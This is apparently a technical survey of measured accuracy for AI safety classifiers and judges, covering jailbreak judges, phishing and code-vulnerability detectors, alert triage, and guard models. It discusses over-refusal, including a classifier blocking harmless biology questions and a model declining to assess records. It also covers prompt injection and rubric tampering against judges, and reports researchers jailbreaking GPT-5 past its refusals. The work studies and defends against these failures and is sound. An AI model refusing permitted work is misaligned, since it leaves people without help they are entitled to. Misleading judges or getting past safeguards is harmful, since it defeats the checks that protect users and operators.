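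A small test by an unidentified author, seconds0's *fable5 classifier fpr*, sent Fable 5 120 harmless questions from the MMLU exam, 15 on each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

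Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. If the results are reliable, Fable 5's safeguards reacted to biology as a subject rather than to dangerous requests within it. The result for computer security is less informative, because a classifier that wrongly blocked 18% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none out of 15. Exam questions also differ from those of a security analyst, who might ask a chatbot to explain a piece of malicious code.

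Anthropic reports that in cyber-misuse tests of its programming tool Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Those refusals came from the model rather than from a separate classifier. None of these figures is the false-positive rate of a deployed cyber-misuse classifier, so a security company would have to measure that rate on its own harmless work.

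### Near-chance accuracy on flagged replies

The most pessimistic evidence on replies comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026), which compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier released with HarmBench. It concluded that the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average.

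The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent them to four open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one each from the Llama and Qwen families. They used the plain requests as well as four automated methods of getting past a model's refusals. Human readers saw the original request and the reply, and scored the reply from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

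Schwinn and colleagues studied three changes that can make replies unlike those on which developers validated a judge:

- **The attack:** some methods produce garbled or unusual replies.
- **The answering model:** each model has its own style, and the smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge.
- **The subject:** accuracy differed between kinds of harm and between individual requests.

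These changes also interact. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on plain requests ranged from 45% for replies from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for replies from the largest Gemma model.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because JailJudge's AUROC on replies from Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. At 0.48, it ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one slightly less than half the time.

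The main limit of the study is that the researchers ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on all the models' replies and had people label only the ones it flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result describes accuracy on hard cases rather than ordinary traffic. For example, if a judge correctly labels all 9,000 refusals in a set of 10,000 replies but only half of the other 1,000, its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the difficult replies. The sample also leaves out any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

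The paper's percentages for harmful and harmless replies appear to be swapped. It lists 1,437 harmful replies as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is about 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right, because the paper also describes fewer replies at each higher harm score. If so, nearly four in five of the labelled replies were false alarms by StrongREJECT.

Combining judges did not reliably help. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge's accuracy was 0.54 overall but only 0.17 on replies that the other three all misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 0.54, so the judges seem to share weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues also found 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy, but this figure may be somewhat optimistic because they selected the requests by the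 judges' accuracy on the same labels.

### One set of replies, four attack rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) reported much better results for the same HarmBench classifier, which was right on 90.1% of 596 human-labelled replies. The difference fits the selection effect in the March study, but Gao's test probably also favoured the classifier, because HarmBench's developers had collected these replies to validate it.

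Gao also tested three small general-purpose models, each with a short prompt asking whether the reply complied with the harmful request. Three people had labelled every reply, and the majority label was used. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the share of replies that each judge classified as harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
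| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |

Researchers who test attacks on chatbots usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. If these 596 replies came from one new attack, a paper could report a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending only on the judge. A developer who switched from the 53% judge to the 3% judge while testing a new defence would seem to have stopped nearly all the attacks, even if the defence had changed none of the replies.

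The three prompted judges rarely flagged harmless replies, but two of them missed most of the harmful ones. Gao recommends dedicated classifiers for this task, but the evidence covers only small open models with one untuned prompt. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, the same Qwen2.5 7B did better on average than every specialised model tested, so the prompt or the kind of reply may explain much of its low recall here. Gao also found that text added to mislead the judges could fool both kinds.

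False alarms matter even more when researchers try an attack many times and count it as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless replies has about a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm. One method in the March study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a false success would be almost certain. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, this method had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

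Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If only one flagged reply in five is really harmful, there is a 20% chance that an attack with a single flagged reply worked. With ten flagged replies and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 89%.

### Correcting a reported rate

Both studies correct the reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, this lowers the reported rate from 53% to about 44% (53% × 0.835), close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same correction lowers the reported 3% even further, although the true figure is much higher. Gao notes that correcting for precision cannot make up for low recall.

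A more general correction uses the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*. If π is the true share of harmful replies, the judge flags a share *r* that includes both correct detections and false alarms:

$$r = \pi t + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier has a *t* of 0.974 and an *f* of about 0.16. If it flags 20% of the replies to a different attack, the formula gives a true rate of harmful replies of about 5%, while multiplying the 20% by the old precision gives 16.7%. The second answer is too high because precision falls when harmful replies become rarer.

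The formula works badly for a judge with low recall. For Qwen2.5-3B, *t* − *f* is only about 0.05, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by about 19 points. The formula also assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same for the new replies, and the March study gives reasons to doubt this when the attack or the answering model changes.

Labelling a random sample of the new replies avoids that assumption. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 replies, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. If 80 of the first group and 5 of the second are harmful, the estimated rate is:

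$$0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.275$$

The reported rate of 30% falls to 27.5%. Without the sample of unflagged replies, the estimate would be 24%, because it would leave out the harmful replies that the judge missed. The number of missed replies is the least certain part of the estimate. Finding 5 harmful replies in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share of roughly 2% to 11%, so the judge could have missed about 11 to 79 of the 700 unflagged replies. Labelling more unflagged replies would narrow that range.

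### Chinese and other languages

Llama Guard 4 seems to do worse outside English. In *TRACE*, its F1 was 69.1% on English prompts and 57.4% on Chinese ones. In *Exstill*, it trailed the developers' model by more in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese than in English.

The other 17 guard models in *TRACE* scored higher in Chinese than in English on both prompts and final replies. The Chinese prompts were not translations of the English ones and may have been easier or more often unsafe, so the higher scores do not show that the models understand Chinese better. A developer could measure a language gap directly by translating the same messages and having speakers of each language check the labels.

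*Who Judges the Judges?* covers Chinese replies in more detail. It uses 35,508 replies from four large models to deliberately altered versions of risky questions, and about 20% of the replies are unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label for disputed content, so the table gives its results twice, first with that label counted as unsafe and then as safe.

| Guard model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
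|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% |

The accuracy figures for the same tests look much better. NeMo Guard was right on 80.7% of the replies, only slightly more than the roughly 80% that a program would get right by never flagging anything. The results also leave out replies for which a guard model gave no readable verdict. NeMo Guard had 625 of these, or 1.8% of the total.

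Some of the disagreement comes from the policy behind the labels. For example, a model accurately translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. The benchmark labels the translation unsafe because it repeats the message without a warning, while YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe. A translation company would probably also consider it safe. Language models also assigned most of the reference labels. Human experts checked only samples, ranging from 20% of the cases where the first three models agreed to 80% of those where all three differed.

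PolyGuard's result is the hardest to reconcile with other tests. Its 8-billion-parameter version had the best F1 on prompts in *TRACE*, at 91.2%, and one of the best on replies, at 84.2%. But in the Chinese test, PolyGuard flagged more than two-thirds of the safe replies. The tests may have used different versions or settings of PolyGuard, but they also used different kinds of safe replies. Every question in the Chinese test was risky, so a model that judged the question instead of the reply would flag even a clear refusal. A developer can check for this error by giving the judge harmful questions, each followed by a plain refusal. The judge should label every refusal safe.

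## Measured accuracy on phishing, vulnerable code and security alerts

A judge that checks a chatbot's reply usually has all the text it needs. But the right label for an email, code or a security alert often depends on facts outside the text, such as who really sent the email or which other code calls a function.

### Phishing email

A phishing judge typically reads an email's subject and body and returns "phishing" or "legitimate". A real supplier and a fraudster could use the same words to ask an accountant to pay an invoice into a new bank account. A human analyst would check the sender's domain, see where the links lead and look for earlier messages from the supplier.

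*User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) reports that language models used alone often flag legitimate email. To reduce these errors, its system gives the model some of the context it lacks. For each new message, the system retrieves a few legitimate emails the user received in the past, looks up the reputation of the domains and links, and adds both to the prompt.

The two labels also do not separate whether an email is malicious from whether the recipient wants it. An advertisement can be unwanted without being an attempt to steal a password. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) therefore uses three labels: phishing, spam and valid. The researchers generated 23,100 variants of real emails to test Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first with only the subject and body, then with the sender, links and attachment details added.

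*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports true-positive and false-positive rates for three older models in four languages. Each cell shows the true-positive rate first.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.9% / 10.0% | 88.9% / 2.4% | 100% / 24.1% |
| Chinese | 88.9% / 14.1% | 100% / 17.1% | 100% / 44.7% |
| Hindi | 100% / 14.1% | 100% / 24.7% | 100% / 41.2% |
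| Bangla | 88.9% / 12.9% | 100% / 30.6% | 100% / 44.1% |

These percentages come from only 9 phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones in each language. A true-positive rate of 88.9% means the model missed one phishing email, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%. The false-positive rates, based on 170 emails, are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4 legitimate emails in English and 52 in Bangla, so a company that tested it only in English could badly underestimate the false alarms in its Bangla mail. Grok-3 caught all nine English phishing emails but was right on only 77% of the English set, while a program that never flagged anything would be right on 95%. These results cover only language models, so they do not show whether a judge would improve on a company's existing spam filter.

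The small multilingual test cannot support a firm accuracy figure for any current model, but researchers have the material for a larger test. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) analyses 2.9 million real phishing emails that an industry group collected over 13 months. It examines the emails' content and does not measure the accuracy of detectors. It also removes text hidden from the recipient, which phishing emails routinely contain to evade detection. A judge that reads an email's raw source may therefore classify words the recipient cannot see. A convincing test would run current models on such a collection together with ordinary mail from the same period.

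### Vulnerable and repaired functions

A code judge usually reads one function and returns "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A human reviewer would also read the code that calls the function, to see whether an attacker can control its input, and might run the program to reproduce the fault. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a manual inspection which found that many functions in research datasets are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. A judge that reads only the function cannot establish that kind of vulnerability.

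Their own study pairs each function that has a known flaw with the same function after its developers repaired it. The two versions share most of their text, so a judge that reacts to programming style or risky-looking operations tends to give them the same label. A judge gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.

The table shows results for 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. One function in each pair is vulnerable. The true-positive and false-positive rates are calculated from the published shares of pairs with each outcome.

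| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Pairs right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4% | 56.7% | 25.4% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0% | 55.2% | 17.7% | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 71.7% | 17.3% | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 83.8% | 11.1% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51.3% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6% | 73.0% | 8.2% | 0.608 |

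GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but a program that flagged every function would score 0.667, almost the same.

The share of pairs right can also mislead. If a judge ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p*, it gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). A coin toss therefore gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models in the full study. But the coin also reverses 25% of pairs, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 reverses only 1.9%. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the right ones. The result equals the true-positive rate *t* minus the false-positive rate *f*, because a pair with both versions flagged adds equally to each:

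$$P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{reversed}} = t - f$$

This difference is zero for any judge that ignores the code. It was 21.7 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 15.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For 37 of the 68 models, most of them small open ones, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A judge can also give the right label for the wrong reason. When GPT-5.2 correctly flagged a vulnerable function, it also flagged the repaired version almost nine times out of ten. Unless the repaired version has another flaw, the label did not depend on the fault the developers had fixed. A programmer who acted on the judge's explanation could change the wrong line and leave the real flaw in place. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite another test that scored the explanation as well as the labels. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed on 22.5% of pairs and the much smaller Qwen3-4B on 7.5%, although small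 and large models often score within a few points of each other on labels alone.

The fixed format was not the main cause of these low scores. The prompt required the verdict on the first line, where a simple parser read it. Having other language models read the full analysis instead typically changed the share of pairs answered correctly by only 0.1 percentage points. Ministral-3-8B was one exception. It often put the verdict in bold, which the parser could not read, and a more tolerant parser raised its score from 8.3% to 11.4%.

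Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested whether the models' internal activity contained information that their verdicts did not use. They trained a simple classifier on that activity to pick the vulnerable version in each pair. On pairs of nearly equal length, it was typically correct 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a conventional classifier based on the words in the code. The written verdicts of the six models they compared this way ranked pairs correctly only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is chance.

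However, the internal signal may reflect a surface feature of the code. Developers usually repair a flaw by adding a check, and the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. When the repair removed code instead, the classifier's typical accuracy fell to 55%. It had probably learned to detect added code, which does not always mean a function is safe.

Repaired functions are an especially hard kind of harmless code, so the false-positive rates in the table should not be applied to a whole program. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested single functions in several languages and found false-positive rates of 10% to 50% for six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model specialised for security had a rate of 9.7% and a precision of 90.4%, the best of those tested. Specialisation does not always help, although Dahiya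 and colleagues argue for it. For the seven security-trained models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates was only −3 to +4 percentage points.

*TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 labelled both functions correctly in 90.8% of pairs from PrimeVul, a public dataset, which conflicts with the rest of the evidence. The seven models in the table got between 7% and 18% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not test GPT-4.1, but they put the best earlier result for an untuned model on any public set of pairs at about 22%. A system of several cooperating agents reached 64% on PrimeVul. The reason for the conflict is unclear, so other researchers would need to repeat the GPT-4.1 result before a developer relied on it.

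### Flaws disclosed after the models' release

PrimeVul and similar datasets are older than the models in these comparisons, so the models may have been trained on the functions or their fixes. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) reduced this risk by using 200 flaws in Linux and Chromium that became public from May 2025 onwards. It also included the other functions in the affected files, for a total of 13,326 functions, about 2% of them known to be vulnerable. This is closer to the mix a developer would find when scanning a real program.

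Their conventional baselines were detectors trained on labelled code. One of them, LineVul, had an F1 of 91% on the dataset it was trained on but only 6.9% on the new flaws. Its true-positive rate fell from 86% to 35%, and its false-positive rate on the new functions was about 18%. Vulnerable functions were also rarer in the new set, but that alone would have lowered the F1 only to about 88%, so most of the drop came from worse detection on unfamiliar code. The best baseline, ReVeal, had an F1 of 8.7%, with a true-positive rate of 24% and a false-positive rate of about 8%.

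Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open language models, none of them among the strongest available. The models had to return a JSON object with the label "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable". Mistral-Small-24B did best when the prompt included worked examples, but its F1 was only 5.4%, compared with 3.9% for a program that flagged every function. It flagged at least one affected function for 46% of the flaws but got only 5.8% of the pairs of vulnerable and repaired code right. The published scores for the language models do not include separate true-positive and false-positive rates.

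Unusable replies explain some of the low scores. When prompted for step-by-step analysis, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an F1 of 1.4% if unusable replies counted as failures and 5.7% if they were excluded. Even with them excluded, it got only 2.5% of pairs right, so a stricter reply format would not have made it a useful detector.

The same prompt instructed the model to consider whether the function alone provided enough evidence, but still required it to choose one of the two labels. A third label, such as "depends on caller", would let the program fetch the calling code and query the model again.

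The four open models were poor detectors of recent flaws, but these results don't establish how the strongest models of 2026 would perform on flaws disclosed after their release. Lu and Lagaisse also treated every function outside the known repairs as harmless, although some may contain unreported flaws.

### Malicious files

A vulnerable program contains a mistake, while a malicious one is written to do harm. A judge may therefore need information about what a file does when it runs and whether the user asked for that behaviour. For example, a script that deletes thousands of files could be malware or a routine clean-up tool.

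Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave eleven models the tools to investigate real security incidents. Six of the 25 cases involved malicious programs, scripts or documents. On the easy ones, GPT-5 answered an average of 92% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the medium cases with 81%, but both models scored just over 40% on the hard ones. Neither answered every question correctly in more than one of the six cases.

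These scores measure how well the models investigated incidents, rather than how well they chose between "malicious" and "harmless". Every incident in this part of the study was a real attack, so the results cannot show how often the models would flag harmless files.

### Security alerts

Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, such as repeated failed requests to a web server. In the first stage of triage, a judge either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human analyst. Many alerts need no further action. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that puts the false-positive rate close to 99% and industry reports that put it at 40% to 45%.

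The term "false positive" can cover two situations. A rule may have misidentified the activity, or it may have correctly detected suspicious-looking activity that is normal at that company, such as an administrator's weekly network scan. An analyst can dismiss both alerts, but only the first points to a faulty rule. If a judge returns "dismiss" for both, its output doesn't show which situation occurred.

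Current models can do well when they receive the relevant evidence. In Jajodia and colleagues' investigations of recorded network traffic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 86% of questions correctly in medium-difficulty cases, and GPT-5 averaged 85%. In a live system, however, the judge often has to find the relevant records first.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1's search for evidence as well as its verdicts. They replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a searchable log system. The test contained 225 alerts related to the attack (18%) and 1,022 harmless ones. For each alert, GPT-4.1 could search the surrounding records before dismissing or escalating it. The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts and scores.

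| Method | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a verdict | 59.6% | 0.1% |
| Repeated searches, each guided by the last result | 48.4% | 1.5% |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 45.8% | 0.3% |
| Investigation, then self-review | 48.9% | 6.4% |
| Investigation, then self-written checking questions | 29.8% | 6.8% |
| AIDA, a redesigned system | 96.9% | 1.2% |

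The first five methods dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and extra computation did not help. The method with checking questions used more than six times as many tokens as the simplest one and caught half as many attacks.

Missing context was closely linked to these errors. The model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it searched repeatedly but found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. It often treated an empty result as evidence that nothing had happened, though it may only have searched the wrong computer or the wrong hour. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rate changed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

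Self-review usually lowered accuracy, correcting 16 wrong verdicts but reversing 79 right ones. The checking questions corrected 25 and reversed 132. In most of the self-review reversals, the model had found no new records, so it was reinterpreting evidence it had already seen.

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to address these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a provisional verdict. A second agent challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third then decides the case or orders another round of searches. It can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the investigation has been thorough enough, so an empty search alone is not enough. In the test, the third agent corrected 31 provisional verdicts and reversed no correct ones. AIDA also reached an F1 of 0.952 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, which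 suggests that the procedure mattered more than model size.

AIDA's result is the strongest in this field, but the test favoured it. Tsegai and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts they later used to score it. They also did not compare it with conventional classifiers, which would need labelled examples from the company's own network. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a simple baseline that escalated every alert from those rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

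Nobody could have chosen that filter so confidently in advance, and it would fail on a network where harmless software often sends bad requests. It still shows that one recorded attack is not enough to establish how well AIDA recognises attacks in general. AIDA's precision was about 95% in this test, but it would fall to about 45% if only 1% of incoming alerts were real.

### Refusals in BioFirewall's comparison

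GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors in Jajodia and colleagues' tests until they used a jailbreak to make it complete the cases. A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers count such refusals.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, compared three prompted models with a specialised classifier for screening biological designs. The test had 844 records, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for hazardous material and 362 were harmless controls. A model could allow, flag or refuse a record, but it could also decline to assess the record at all. Ali and colleagues report the results under two readings of that last response:

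- **Reading A** leaves out every record that the model declined to assess.
- **Reading B** includes all 844 records and counts each decision not to assess as a hazard warning.

The table gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Model | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.024 / 0.000 | 0.832 / 0.376 |
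| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.281 / 0.015 | 0.830 / 0.080 |

Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 399 hazardous records and 136 harmless ones. It flagged only 2 of the 83 hazardous records it did assess. Under reading B, all of its false alarms and all but two of its correct warnings are therefore refusals. These refusals are not assessments, but they carry some information because the model declined hazardous records more often than harmless ones.

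The reading that applies to an operator depends on the software around the model. Reading B applies if that software fails closed. If it fails open, Claude Sonnet 5 would stop 2 of the 482 hazardous records (0.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 would stop 32 (6.6%).

The specialised classifier caught 72% of the hazardous records with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, while a conventional search for similar known cases caught 20.7% at the same rate. Under reading B, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 83.0% with a false-positive rate of 8.0%, and the classifier caught 98.8% at that rate. This supports using a specialised model for data that general-purpose models rarely have to classify. However, the developers ran the comparison themselves, all three prompted models came from Anthropic, and the 72% figure has a confidence interval of 43% to 89%. The released software also uses a separate, simpler classifier than the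 one tested.

Claude Haiku 4.5 declined nothing and allowed all 482 hazardous records. It gave varied and specific reasons, and it described some of the records reasonably but wrongly concluded that they were safe. Its only warning was about a harmless record, which it rejected because it mistook valid characters for invalid ones.

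## Input written to mislead the judge

Unlike a bank customer asking a question, the sender of a phishing email wants the wrong label and can keep rewriting the email until the judge returns "legitimate". Spam filters have always faced such senders, but a language-model judge has an additional weakness because it receives the email and its instructions in the same input. In published tests, misleading input has reversed many judges' verdicts while leaving the harmful content in place.

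### Instructions and data in one prompt

ABC Company's judge receives the policy, the employee's message and the yes-or-no question as one sequence of tokens. Training may lead it to give the policy more weight, but words in the message can still influence the answer as if they were part of the policy.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Constrained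 decoding strictly limits what a judge can return, but no equivalent safeguard stops the judge from following instructions in the text it reads.

He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. A judge's privilege is the power to let a message through.

A judge's average miss rate can understate the risk from a determined attacker. If a judge misses 5% of hostile messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 20 different versions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts, and can reuse a version that works. The NCSC advises developers to log enough activity to spot failed attempts, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. A program that judges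 each message separately and keeps no count of refusals would not detect repeated failures.

### What a fixed label set prevents

A fixed label set limits what a successful attack can do. Suppose a judge screens incoming email and passes its result to an AI agent that can search the inbox. If the judge could write freely, it might repeat an instruction from a malicious email, and the agent might follow it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends fixed labels and schemas between such steps because they remove the free text an attacker could use to pass instructions or data. A choice between two labels carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to contain a command or a password.

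Adding an explanation field reopens that channel. The customer-service format described earlier combines fixed labels with a reply of up to 400 characters, which is long enough to contain an instruction. A developer who wants explanations can store them for human analysts and pass only the label to the agent.

The sender of a phishing email needs only the label "legitimate", which has to be on the list of allowed labels. An attacker might also want false "phishing" verdicts, for instance to fill the review queue so that staff have less time for a real attack. According to OpenAI's guide, structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but "don't fully remove" it.

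### Weaknesses in training, policy and use

Al Masoud and colleagues divide attacks on judges by when they happen. During development, an attacker may tamper with the judge's training data or its rubric, the written criteria it applies. Once the judge is in use, the attacker manipulates the text the judge reads by adding instructions or changing the text's surface form.

Ordinary tests can fail to reveal a tampered rubric. In one experiment in the survey, edited rubrics reduced judges' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by up to 27.9%, although the judges still did well on the standard validation set. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics more highly than the originals. A company should therefore control who can edit a judge's policy, and should retest the judge on messages from the company's own application.

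The prompt also affects how well a judge resists attacks. In a comparison of 12 models, changing only the prompt template shifted resistance by up to 40 percentage points. A developer who chooses a prompt for its accuracy on ordinary messages could unknowingly pick one that is easy to mislead, so the test set should include hostile messages too.

### Keeping untrusted text apart

One defence is to mark where the untrusted text begins and ends. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking data as separate from instructions makes injection harder, and even simple XML tags can help. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in user messages rather than developer messages, which take precedence over other parts of the prompt. Model developers can also train models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. Tests can show that these measures stop more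 of the known attacks, but new attacks may still succeed because the model processes instructions and data as one sequence.

Withholding untrusted text from the judge gives a stronger guarantee. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether a programming agent may carry out an action without asking the user. The agent reads files and web pages that could contain injections. The judge sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so a hostile web page can influence it only by changing what the agent tries to do. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might write a persuasive justification for a dangerous action.

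Because the judge does not see the results of earlier actions, it cannot tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job the user never named found the job's number in a search or made it up. Even so, the judge did worse on a test of overreaching actions when Anthropic included those results and the agent's explanations. The judge missed the fewest overreaching actions when it saw only the proposed actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

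A phishing judge cannot use this defence fully, because the untrusted email is the text it has to classify.

### Training on hostile examples

Al Masoud and colleagues describe a judge that researchers trained on examples of one kind of misleading answer. Afterwards it accepted almost none of these answers, and its general judgement remained about as good as GPT-4o's. The same research found that software could generate new misleading answers, so a list of known ones would not have been an adequate defence. A good result after such training shows resistance to attacks similar to those in the training data, but resistance to new kinds of attack has to be tested separately.

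Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computation by 23.7%.

Its false alarms depended heavily on the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from the MMLU exam but 26.05% on harder ones from GPQA, a test of expert knowledge. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of resistance. A company that serves chemists should therefore measure false alarms on expert questions, since an average over all users could hide a high rate among chemists.

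### Two judges with shared errors

An operator can run two judges on every message and block it if either one flags it. A hostile message then gets through only if both judges miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

If judges A and B each miss 10% of hostile messages and their errors are independent, 1% of those messages, or 10 in 1,000, get past both. But the messages that mislead A may also be difficult for B. If B misses 60% of the messages that A misses, 6% of all hostile messages, or 60 in 1,000, get past both, even though B still misses only 10% overall.

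Dependence of this size is plausible. In tests reported by Al Masoud and colleagues, inputs that misled one open model also misled another 50% to 63% of the time. If the same held for A and B, their joint miss rate would be 5% to 6.3%. Those tests covered judgements of writing, code and arguments, not "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so the rate for a pair of security judges could be higher or lower. Operators can measure it by running both judges on the same attacks and counting how many of A's misses B catches.

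Using several models with different designs can help. In the same tests, attackers evaded single defences 32% to 67% of the time, but evaded a committee of seven such models only 10% to 19% of the time. Running seven models on every message is expensive, however. If one vote is enough to block a message, false alarms also add up across the models, as they do across several self-checks. A majority rule would raise far fewer false alarms but let through any attack that misled four of the seven models.

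### A two-stage classifier for chatbot traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic, like OpenAI, runs a cheap classifier first and a larger one only on what it selects. The system screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. As the chatbot writes, a linear probe computes a score from a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activity. This costs almost nothing because the chatbot has already computed that activity.
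2. If the score stays below a threshold, the conversation continues.
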